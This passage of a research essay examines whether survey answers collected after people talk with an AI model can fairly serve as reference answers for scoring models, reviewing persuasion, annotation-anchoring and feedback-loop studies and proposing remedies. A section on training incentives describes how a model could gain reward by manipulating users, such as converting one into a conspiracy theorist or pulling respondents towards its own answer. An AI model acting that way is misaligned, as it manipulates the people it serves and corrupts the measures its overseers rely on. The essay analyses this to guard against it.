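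A model that changes its own position too easily can also fail to bring people together, even if it doesn't push them apart. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), participants debated one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to rate its own agreement in light of the conversation. On a five-point scale, its position had changed by an average of 1.19 points, compared with 0.87 for the participants. The model accounted for most of the change in 44 of 84 debates, and the participant in 22. When the model was given information about the participant's background and opinions, its position changed more, by 1.48 points.

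Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted. The change of 0.87 points on a five-point scale isn't small, but a comparison group that read a fixed statement against their view, and could search the web, changed by 0.75 points, so the debate added little. A model's rating of its own position is also a rough measure, because a model asked for its position after a long debate may summarise the debate instead.

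This may explain the gap between the parties. A Republican in a deliberative poll may spend a weekend with Democrats who still disagree at the end of it. In a chat, the model may not disagree at all, or the disagreement may end after four messages. Most people who talked to the models in the DeliberationBench experiment probably never faced a committed opponent, since the models had no instruction to act as one.

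The effect of a discussion can depend on who the partner is. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a GPT-4.1 chatbot took on a party identity and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Polarisation fell when the chatbot didn't behave as people expected of its party. The measures included how warmly people felt towards each party and how much they thought its supporters would agree with them, so this is a different kind of polarisation from the gap in policy views.

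Sycophancy may not be needed to explain the increase in spread, either. Someone who marks 5 because she has never thought about hydrogen fuel may move to 3 or 7 once she knows more. People in the middle may find they have a view when they have to talk about the topic, as in the interviews by Austin and colleagues.

### Whether a private chat can replace deliberation

Some critics would reject this comparison. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that interacting with a machine in isolation isn't deliberation. He was writing about the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group to agree on without its members having to talk to each other. Sætra sees deliberation as a social process that a measure of agreement doesn't capture. In that process, people come to trust and respect each other,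 and their disagreements and emotional reactions help them understand what the others value.

DemNext's *New Paper* describes a related worry about citizens' assemblies, which produce recommendations but also let participants practise skills such as reasoning, dialogue and self-reflection. Automating too much of an assembly could make it run more smoothly but leave people less able to take part in democracy.

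One reply is that a survey has a more modest purpose. It can find out what Ana thinks about donated kidneys without training her as a citizen. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a similar distinction in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They argue that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions and shouldn't automate parts of the process that are valuable in themselves, but can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form opinions. A chat before a survey seems to belong in that informal sphere, as long as nobody treats the results as a vote.

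This addresses the objection about democracy but not a narrower one about the survey answers. Hewitt and colleagues claim only that models influence people in a similar direction to deliberation, and they say the mechanisms may differ. Someone who uses the aided answers as a cheap substitute for a deliberative poll makes the stronger claim that human contact makes no important difference to what people conclude. Ana can read in a chat that older patients suffer while they wait. In a small group, she might meet a man of 61 who has been on dialysis for four years and can tell her that she has misunderstood what the wait is like. The gap between the parties suggests that such meetings do affect answers, at least on political questions.

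Human deliberation can also involve software. In the Meta forums, software managed the small groups, but the arguments came from other participants. The software gave each speaker up to 45 seconds and then called on the next person in the queue.

A model could also prepare people for a discussion with each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares three ways of preparing for a group discussion. The discussion reduced the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group by 0.56 points after people prepared with an AI that guided their reflection, by 0.45 points after they prepared with static material, and by 0.37 points in the third condition. The overall direction of opinion change didn't differ between the three, which is some reassurance that the AI wasn't pushing people towards one side. The smallest reduction was still two thirds of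 the largest, so most of the convergence seems to have come from talking to other people, which a survey that ends after the chat with the model leaves out.

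## Scoring models against answers that models helped to shape

Suppose a survey organisation decides that a ten-minute chat is good enough and collects aided answers from a few thousand people. It could publish these answers, with the reservations above, as what the public thinks after some reflection. Using them as reference answers for scoring models creates a further problem, because a model's score then depends partly on what respondents read in their chats with a model.

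### One equation with two unknowns

Let y be a respondent's unaided answer and m the model's own answer to the same question. Let r be the change that comes from reflection, and a the pull towards the model, as a share of the distance between the two answers. Then

aided answer = y + r + a(m − y)

If a is 0, the model's own position makes no difference. If a is 1 and r is 0, the respondent simply adopts it.

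Ben, another invented respondent, rates the kidney statement 40, and the model's answer is 70. Perhaps he doesn't reflect at all, and the model pulls him 30 percent of the way:

40 + 0 + 0.3 × (70 − 40) = 49

Or perhaps the conversation reminds him of something he had overlooked, and he would have moved just as far if the model had favoured the older patient:

40 + 9 + 0 × (70 − 40) = 49

Either way, the gap between Ben and the model falls from 30 points to 21, and the model's score on the formula of Wightman and colleagues rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The rise is an artefact if the model pulled him towards its answer, but a fair result if he got there by his own reasoning, because the model was closer to his considered view than to his first reaction.

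A researcher who knows only the numbers 40, 49 and 70 can't tell which of these happened. The numbers give one equation, r + 30a = 9, and many other pairs fit it, such as r = 3 with a = 0.2. Another is r = −6 with a = 0.5, in which case Ben's own thinking would have taken him down to 34, away from the model's answer, and the model's pull would have raised him 15 points to 49. Asking another thousand people would make the average more precise but wouldn't provide a second equation.

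Differences between respondents can help separate persuasion from reflection, because persuasion moves people more when they start further from the model's answer. With a = 0.3, someone who starts at 20 moves up 15 points and someone who starts at 60 moves up 3, whereas a uniform reflection effect of 9 points would move both equally. But larger gains among low starters can also occur without persuasion. People who start at 20 may have overlooked more and so change more on reflection, and regression to the mean also raises very low ratings more than middling ones.

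The artefact also gives more persuasive models better scores. Suppose two models both answer 70, but one moves Ben 10 percent of the way towards that answer and the other moves him 50 percent. He ends up at 43 with the first and 55 with the second. If each model is scored against the answer it helped to produce, the gaps are 27 and 15 points, so the second model looks much closer to human values even though both gave the same answer.

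### What happened with text labels

The clearest measurement of this inflation comes from text labelling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal" for people who gave this as a reason for a health decision. Five annotators read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

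A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups could accept or ignore labels suggested by an older model (GPT-4 or Llama 3.1). The suggestions appeared either as a list under the text or already highlighted on the form.

The researchers then scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the labels people gave without adding others. In its simplest form, for a single label, it is

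F1 = 2 × (excerpts that both labelled) / (excerpts the model labelled + excerpts people labelled)

If a model gives a label to 20 excerpts and people give it to 10, with 8 in common, F1 is 16/30, or about 0.53.

Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Neither model's labels changed between the two comparisons. Schroeder and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five annotators had given was 8 percent without suggestions and 38 percent when the form highlighted them in advance.

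The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Without them, annotators found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a decision on data, which made this the rarest of the three personal motivations. With GPT-4's suggestions presented as a list, they found 19, and this motivation tied for second.

The usual quality checks wouldn't have revealed the problem. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, said they understood the task better, and failed the test questions about as often as those without. They also agreed with each other more, which researchers normally take as a sign of reliable labels.

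Some of the suggestions may have been right, though. Annotators can easily overlook one of 20 labels, and those without help often disagreed with each other. Without an independent standard, the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 has the same two possible explanations as Ben's move from 40 to 49.

An older experiment, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), did include a check of this kind. It studied parsers, which are programs that mark the grammatical structure of sentences. Trained students produced three reference analyses of 360 sentences, one by correcting another student's work and the other two by correcting the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser's analysis matched each reference.

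| Reference version | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a student's work | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers nearly tied on the version people made from scratch, but each clearly won on the version made by correcting its own output. Students who hadn't worked on a given sentence then judged the differences without knowing which version was which. They preferred the version made from scratch in 57 to 64 percent of disagreements, so the corrected parser output was on the whole slightly worse, even though it gave both parsers better scores.

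The one exception was analyses that both parsers had produced and a student had approved, where the judges had little or no preference for the human version (52 to 58 percent). So some of the analyses people accepted from the parsers may have been as good as their own.

### From labels to values

Accepting a suggested label differs from changing one's mind in a dialogue. An annotator can accept a label with one click because it is already in the form of the answer. The annotators were also classifying a stranger's remarks about vaccines, whereas Ben may have held his view about fairness for years. If the model only asks questions, Ben has no suggested answer to copy.

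Unlike a list of labels, a dialogue can supply reasons and respond to objections, so the rise of 0.32 in GPT-4's score can't be used to predict the effect in value surveys. Most dialogues probably pull respondents toward the model's answer less than a highlighted label does, but the pull could well be stronger when the respondent knows little about the subject and the model argues for its answer.

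The benchmarks of Wightman and colleagues and of Russo and colleagues use answers that people gave without a model's help. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) also used unaided answers in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, giving 500 moral questions to people and models separately. Hewitt and colleagues collected aided answers, but they compared the changes in people's answers with deliberative polls and didn't score the models' own answers against the aided ones.

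Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, come closer to letting models shape the reference. They took 3,000 situations from Reddit posts and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions, each meant to express one value, such as security or tradition. Then 47 Americans chose among four of these actions for each of about 110 situations. Nobody briefed them, but models had written every option. People's average preferences for ten values correlated at 0.99 with the models' average preferences. The wording of the options may have had little effect on that correlation, but people couldn't choose an action that neither model had written, even if many would have preferred it.

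### Briefing with one model and scoring another

As a precaution, researchers can score a different model from the one that talks to respondents. Suppose talking to model A moves Ben's answer from 40 to 49, and the researchers also score models B and C, which he has never used.

| Scored model | Its answer | Gap to Ben's unaided answer | Gap to his aided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 21 |
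| B | 60 | 20 | 11 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 19 |

Model C is closest to Ben before the conversation, and model B is closest afterwards. B gains 9 points, as many as A, although their answers are 10 points apart. Any model that answers 49 or higher would gain the same. The precaution fails whenever the scored model's answer is on the same side of the respondent's as the briefing model's, even if the two models aren't very similar, and it penalises models on the other side.

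In the labelling experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with unaided people. Schroeder and colleagues didn't score one model on the labels made with the other, but Berzak and colleagues made that comparison with two parsers, Turbo and RBG. Turbo gained 6.9 points on the reference made from its own output and 2.1 points on the one made from RBG's. RBG gained 5.8 points on the reference made from its own output and 2.8 points on the one made from Turbo's. So about a third to a half of the advantage carried over to the other parser.

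For moral questions, the models' reasons may matter more than their verdicts, because the reasons are what respondents read in a briefing. Machidon and colleagues compared both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on the verdict in 91 percent of cases, only slightly more often than pairs of people, who agreed in 88 percent. When models and people judged an everyday action wrong, they also chose from ten moral principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, to explain why. The principles that both members of a pair chose, as a share of those that either chose, came to 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. The last figure includes some weaker models. A briefing by one leading model is thus likely to stress considerations that other leading models also stress and that people would mention less often.

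Huang and colleagues found even greater uniformity. The value preferences of ten American and Chinese models correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models were also close to the human average, so a pull towards them would barely change the average answer, but it would bring people closer together. If Ben is at 20, his sister is at 80 and the model is at 50, moving each person 30 percent of the way towards the model puts Ben at 29 and his sister at 71. The average is still 50, but each person's gap to the model has shrunk from 30 points to 21, so the model would score better on a benchmark that compares it with individuals.

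Some evidence suggests that models differ in their views. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports that models rely on different moral foundations from one another, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews several studies in which most models took similar left-leaning or libertarian positions. It also reviews work suggesting that models reflect the ideology of their creators, with Chinese models favouring centralised government. Researchers therefore need to check, for each question, whether two models differ from the public in the same direction. This takes only the unaided answers and one query to each model.

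### When the answers go into training

A developer might also train the next model on aided answers. Whether this makes things worse depends on who answers the next survey.

Suppose each round uses new respondents who start at 40, nobody reflects, and a stays at 0.3. A model that answers 70 produces aided answers of 49. If the developer trains each new model to give the previous round's aided answer, the next two rounds produce 42.7 and 40.8. The first model's effect fades because every round brings in people whom the earlier models haven't influenced.

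The result is different if people keep what they took from the model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people with personal assistants that learn from them. At each step, a person's values move towards the assistant's picture of them by a share α of the distance, and the picture moves towards the person by a share λ. The influence α(M − V), where M is the picture and V the person's values, has the same form as a(m − y). The full simulation also includes other people's influence and a changing environment. If we leave those out and start the person at 40 and the assistant at 70, they end up at

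(λ × 40 + α × 70) / (λ + α)

When α and λ are equal, this is 55. The gap is zero and the assistant's score is perfect, but half the agreement came from changing the person. The simulation uses assumed values for α and λ, so it shows how such a loop could work but doesn't measure how strong it is among actual users.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a related mistake. A model learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, and they take the repetition as independent confirmation. They become more confident, and the model learns from that too. In their mathematical model, a group of 100 users and one AI fails to converge on the truth if both sides give each other's beliefs more than a tenth of the weight implied by those beliefs' stated confidence. The assumptions are strict, since the users never talk to each other or discount the repetition. But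 a developer who treats aided answers as independent evidence that a model is right also counts the model's opinion twice.

Forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do, and so undermines itself. Other scholars replied that a forecast can still equal the outcome it causes, as long as small changes in the forecast don't make the outcome jump. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) explains that, in the framework Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, a model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it has influenced leaves it unchanged. The person and the assistant who meet at 55 are stable in this sense. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*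 (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible despite such influence, but also shows that they are often undesirable. High accuracy on answers that a model has influenced therefore doesn't guarantee that the influence was good.

Training can also give a model an incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy content he sees, so the system loses 100 points of reward. After that he has changed and likes such content, so the system gains 100 points for each further item. If training scores each step by Bob's reaction at the time, over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him, although he would have objected at the start.

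Something similar could happen if a developer rewarded a model for being close to the answers people give after talking to it. With no reflection, the gap is (1 − a)(m − y), where m is the model's answer, y is the answer people would have given before the conversation, and a is the fraction of the way the model pulls them toward its answer. If y is 40, a model that answers 70 and pulls people 30 percent of the way leaves a gap of 21 points. It could reduce the gap to 12 by answering about 57, which is closer to what people think. It could earn the same reward by still answering 70 and pulling people 60 percent of the way.

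This incentive arises only if the model earns its reward from conversations it conducts during training. If the developer instead uses answers from an earlier survey, the model can't change them, though it may still learn any lean that the survey's briefing model introduced. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that regular retraining would solve the problem, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the researchers he wants more of the same. They compare eight ways to define alignment for people whose preferences change, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that doing nothing is often best.

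### Whether unaided answers are any better

Defenders of aided answers can reply that strictly unaided answers no longer exist. Many people use chatbots for advice, writing and search, so a model may have influenced Ben long before the survey. He may even paste the question into a chatbot while taking the survey, so his "unaided" answer could be the model's.

Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence of such everyday influence. They analysed users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although it rose over time in some cases. They consider this the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. However, people may have used the new versions for different tasks, and a narrower range of concepts in requests to a chatbot isn't the same as a narrower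 range of values.

So far, everyday influence on opinions about a particular policy looks small. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed opinions, while one open conversation changed them considerably. If ordinary use of chatbots had already moved Ben from 39 to 40, the survey's own conversation would still have moved him nine times as far. Also, whatever Ben picked up in daily life is part of what he now thinks, whereas the researchers chose to add the conversation and then credited the model with the result.

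An unaided group may not remain a useful comparison for long. If people get used to asking a chatbot before they form an opinion on anything, even that group's answers will no longer show what people would think without models. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person would have changed if the system had done nothing, which nobody can observe after years of use. Surveys from before chatbots were common can help with questions that organisations have asked for decades, but opinions also change for other reasons.

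The defenders also argue, more convincingly, that if a model gives Ben good reasons and he then agrees with it, perhaps a benchmark should reward the model. We wouldn't normally mark down a teacher because students agree with the textbook at the end of the course. If the model's answer reflects something important about waiting times that Ben doesn't know, a benchmark based on his unaided answer penalises the model for taking that information into account.

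Whether people agree with a model after talking to it isn't a good test of its reasons. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, models could increase people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they could reduce it, and Landes and colleagues found that good reasons didn't make moral advice more persuasive. A benchmark for good reasons should assess them more directly. For example, people who haven't talked to the model could read its reasons alongside the best ones for the opposite answer, without knowing which came from the model. Machidon and colleagues recommend the simpler step of comparing the principles that people and models cite, as well as their verdicts. They warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the stated reasons are what a respondent would hear.

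### Remedies

Researchers who want to use answers given with a model's help should, at a minimum, also ask some randomly chosen respondents the question without any model. If answers to the kidney statement have a standard deviation of 25 points, 300 respondents in each group are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 4 points. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* adds a comparable no-model case to the earlier theory, which considered only models already in use. Comparing the two groups would show that the average rose from 40 to 49, but it would not explain the rise.

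Asking the same people before and after the conversation gives a more precise estimate. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) used this design in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, in which 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. When they had AI help, the students recorded one diagnosis before seeing the AI's and another afterwards. In a survey about values, giving a first answer could make people reluctant to change their minds, so it makes sense to keep a separate unaided group as well.

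Baltay and colleagues also show how the choice of reference affects conclusions. Their AI was trained on a public collection of labelled X-rays. Against labels from the same collection, its help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, a statistically significant gain. Against the judgments of an independent panel, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the first gain was an artefact, because the panel considered 23 of the images too uncertain to use, its members often disagreed, and the estimated effect was only somewhat smaller (odds ratio 1.16 instead of 1.23).

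When people write the aids, no model gains an advantage from having shaped the reference answers, though a leaflet may still favour a model that shares its writers' views. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, similarly consider human-made labels essential for checking GPT-4's text labels, which were generally good but sometimes differed a lot from people's.

Leaflets for every question in a large benchmark would cost too much, but leaflets for 50 randomly chosen questions would be useful. Suppose people who read a leaflet on the kidney question end up at 43 and those who talk to the model end up at 49. If the leaflet has no pull and prompts as much reflection as the chat, 3 points come from reflection and the other 6 from the chat's pull of 0.2. Across the 50 questions, the researchers could check whether the chat answers are consistently closer to the model's than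 the leaflet answers are. If they aren't, it is safer to use the chat for the remaining questions.

Using several models from different developers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), classical methods for combining several imperfect labels assume such independence once the true label is known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that the similarity increases with capability. These results are for questions with right answers, and questions of values have no agreed answer against which to measure errors. But similar answers cause the same practical difficulty. If three models answer 66,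 70 and 74, averaging their influence still pulls Ben towards 70.

Using several models to brief respondents is more useful for detecting circular scoring than for removing it. Researchers could brief each group with a different model and score every model against every group's answers, as Berzak and colleagues did with parsers. A model that does best on the answers it helped to produce has an unfair advantage. But equal results across groups could still reflect a bias that the models share. *JABER* (2026), a study of quality control for labels, describes the same problem with agreement between human and AI annotators.

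Opposed briefings, the design that measures steering, come closest to supplying the missing equation. Suppose the model argues as if its answer were 70 with one random group and as if it were 10 with another, and both groups start at an average of 40. If there is only a pull of 0.3, they end up at 49 and 31. If there is only reflection of 9 points, both end up at 49. In general,

a = (difference between the groups) / (70 − 10)

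so a difference of 18 points gives a = 0.3, and r follows from the first equation. If the groups ended up at 58 and 40, the pull would again be 0.3 and reflection would account for 9 points.

As with steering, researchers could mistake a difference in strength between the two arguments for reflection, and 0.3 probably overstates the effect of an ordinary chat. When collecting the reference answers, they could therefore give everyone both briefings, in random order. Each respondent would hear the best case for both patients before answering, though a stronger case on one side could still move the average.

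Saved transcripts let other researchers check whether the model stated its own answer, made false claims or left out an important fact, but they can't separate the effect of reflection from the model's pull. Discarding every conversation in which the model revealed its answer would leave a sample that is no longer random, because people who ask a model for its opinion may be the ones most inclined to adopt it. Randomly assigning some respondents in advance to a model that withholds its answer would be better. Transcripts of conversations about abortion or organ donation can also contain private medical details, so researchers need people's consent and have to remove those details before sharing the transcripts.

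Finally, researchers can publish two scores for each model, one against unaided answers and one against aided answers, and name the model that conducted the conversations. In the example with three models, readers would see that C is closest to what Ben says by himself and B is closest to what he says after talking to A. The difference between the scores doesn't isolate the artefact, because it also includes the effect of any reflection. But there is a much stronger case for a model that leads on both scores than for one that leads only after another model has talked to the respondents.
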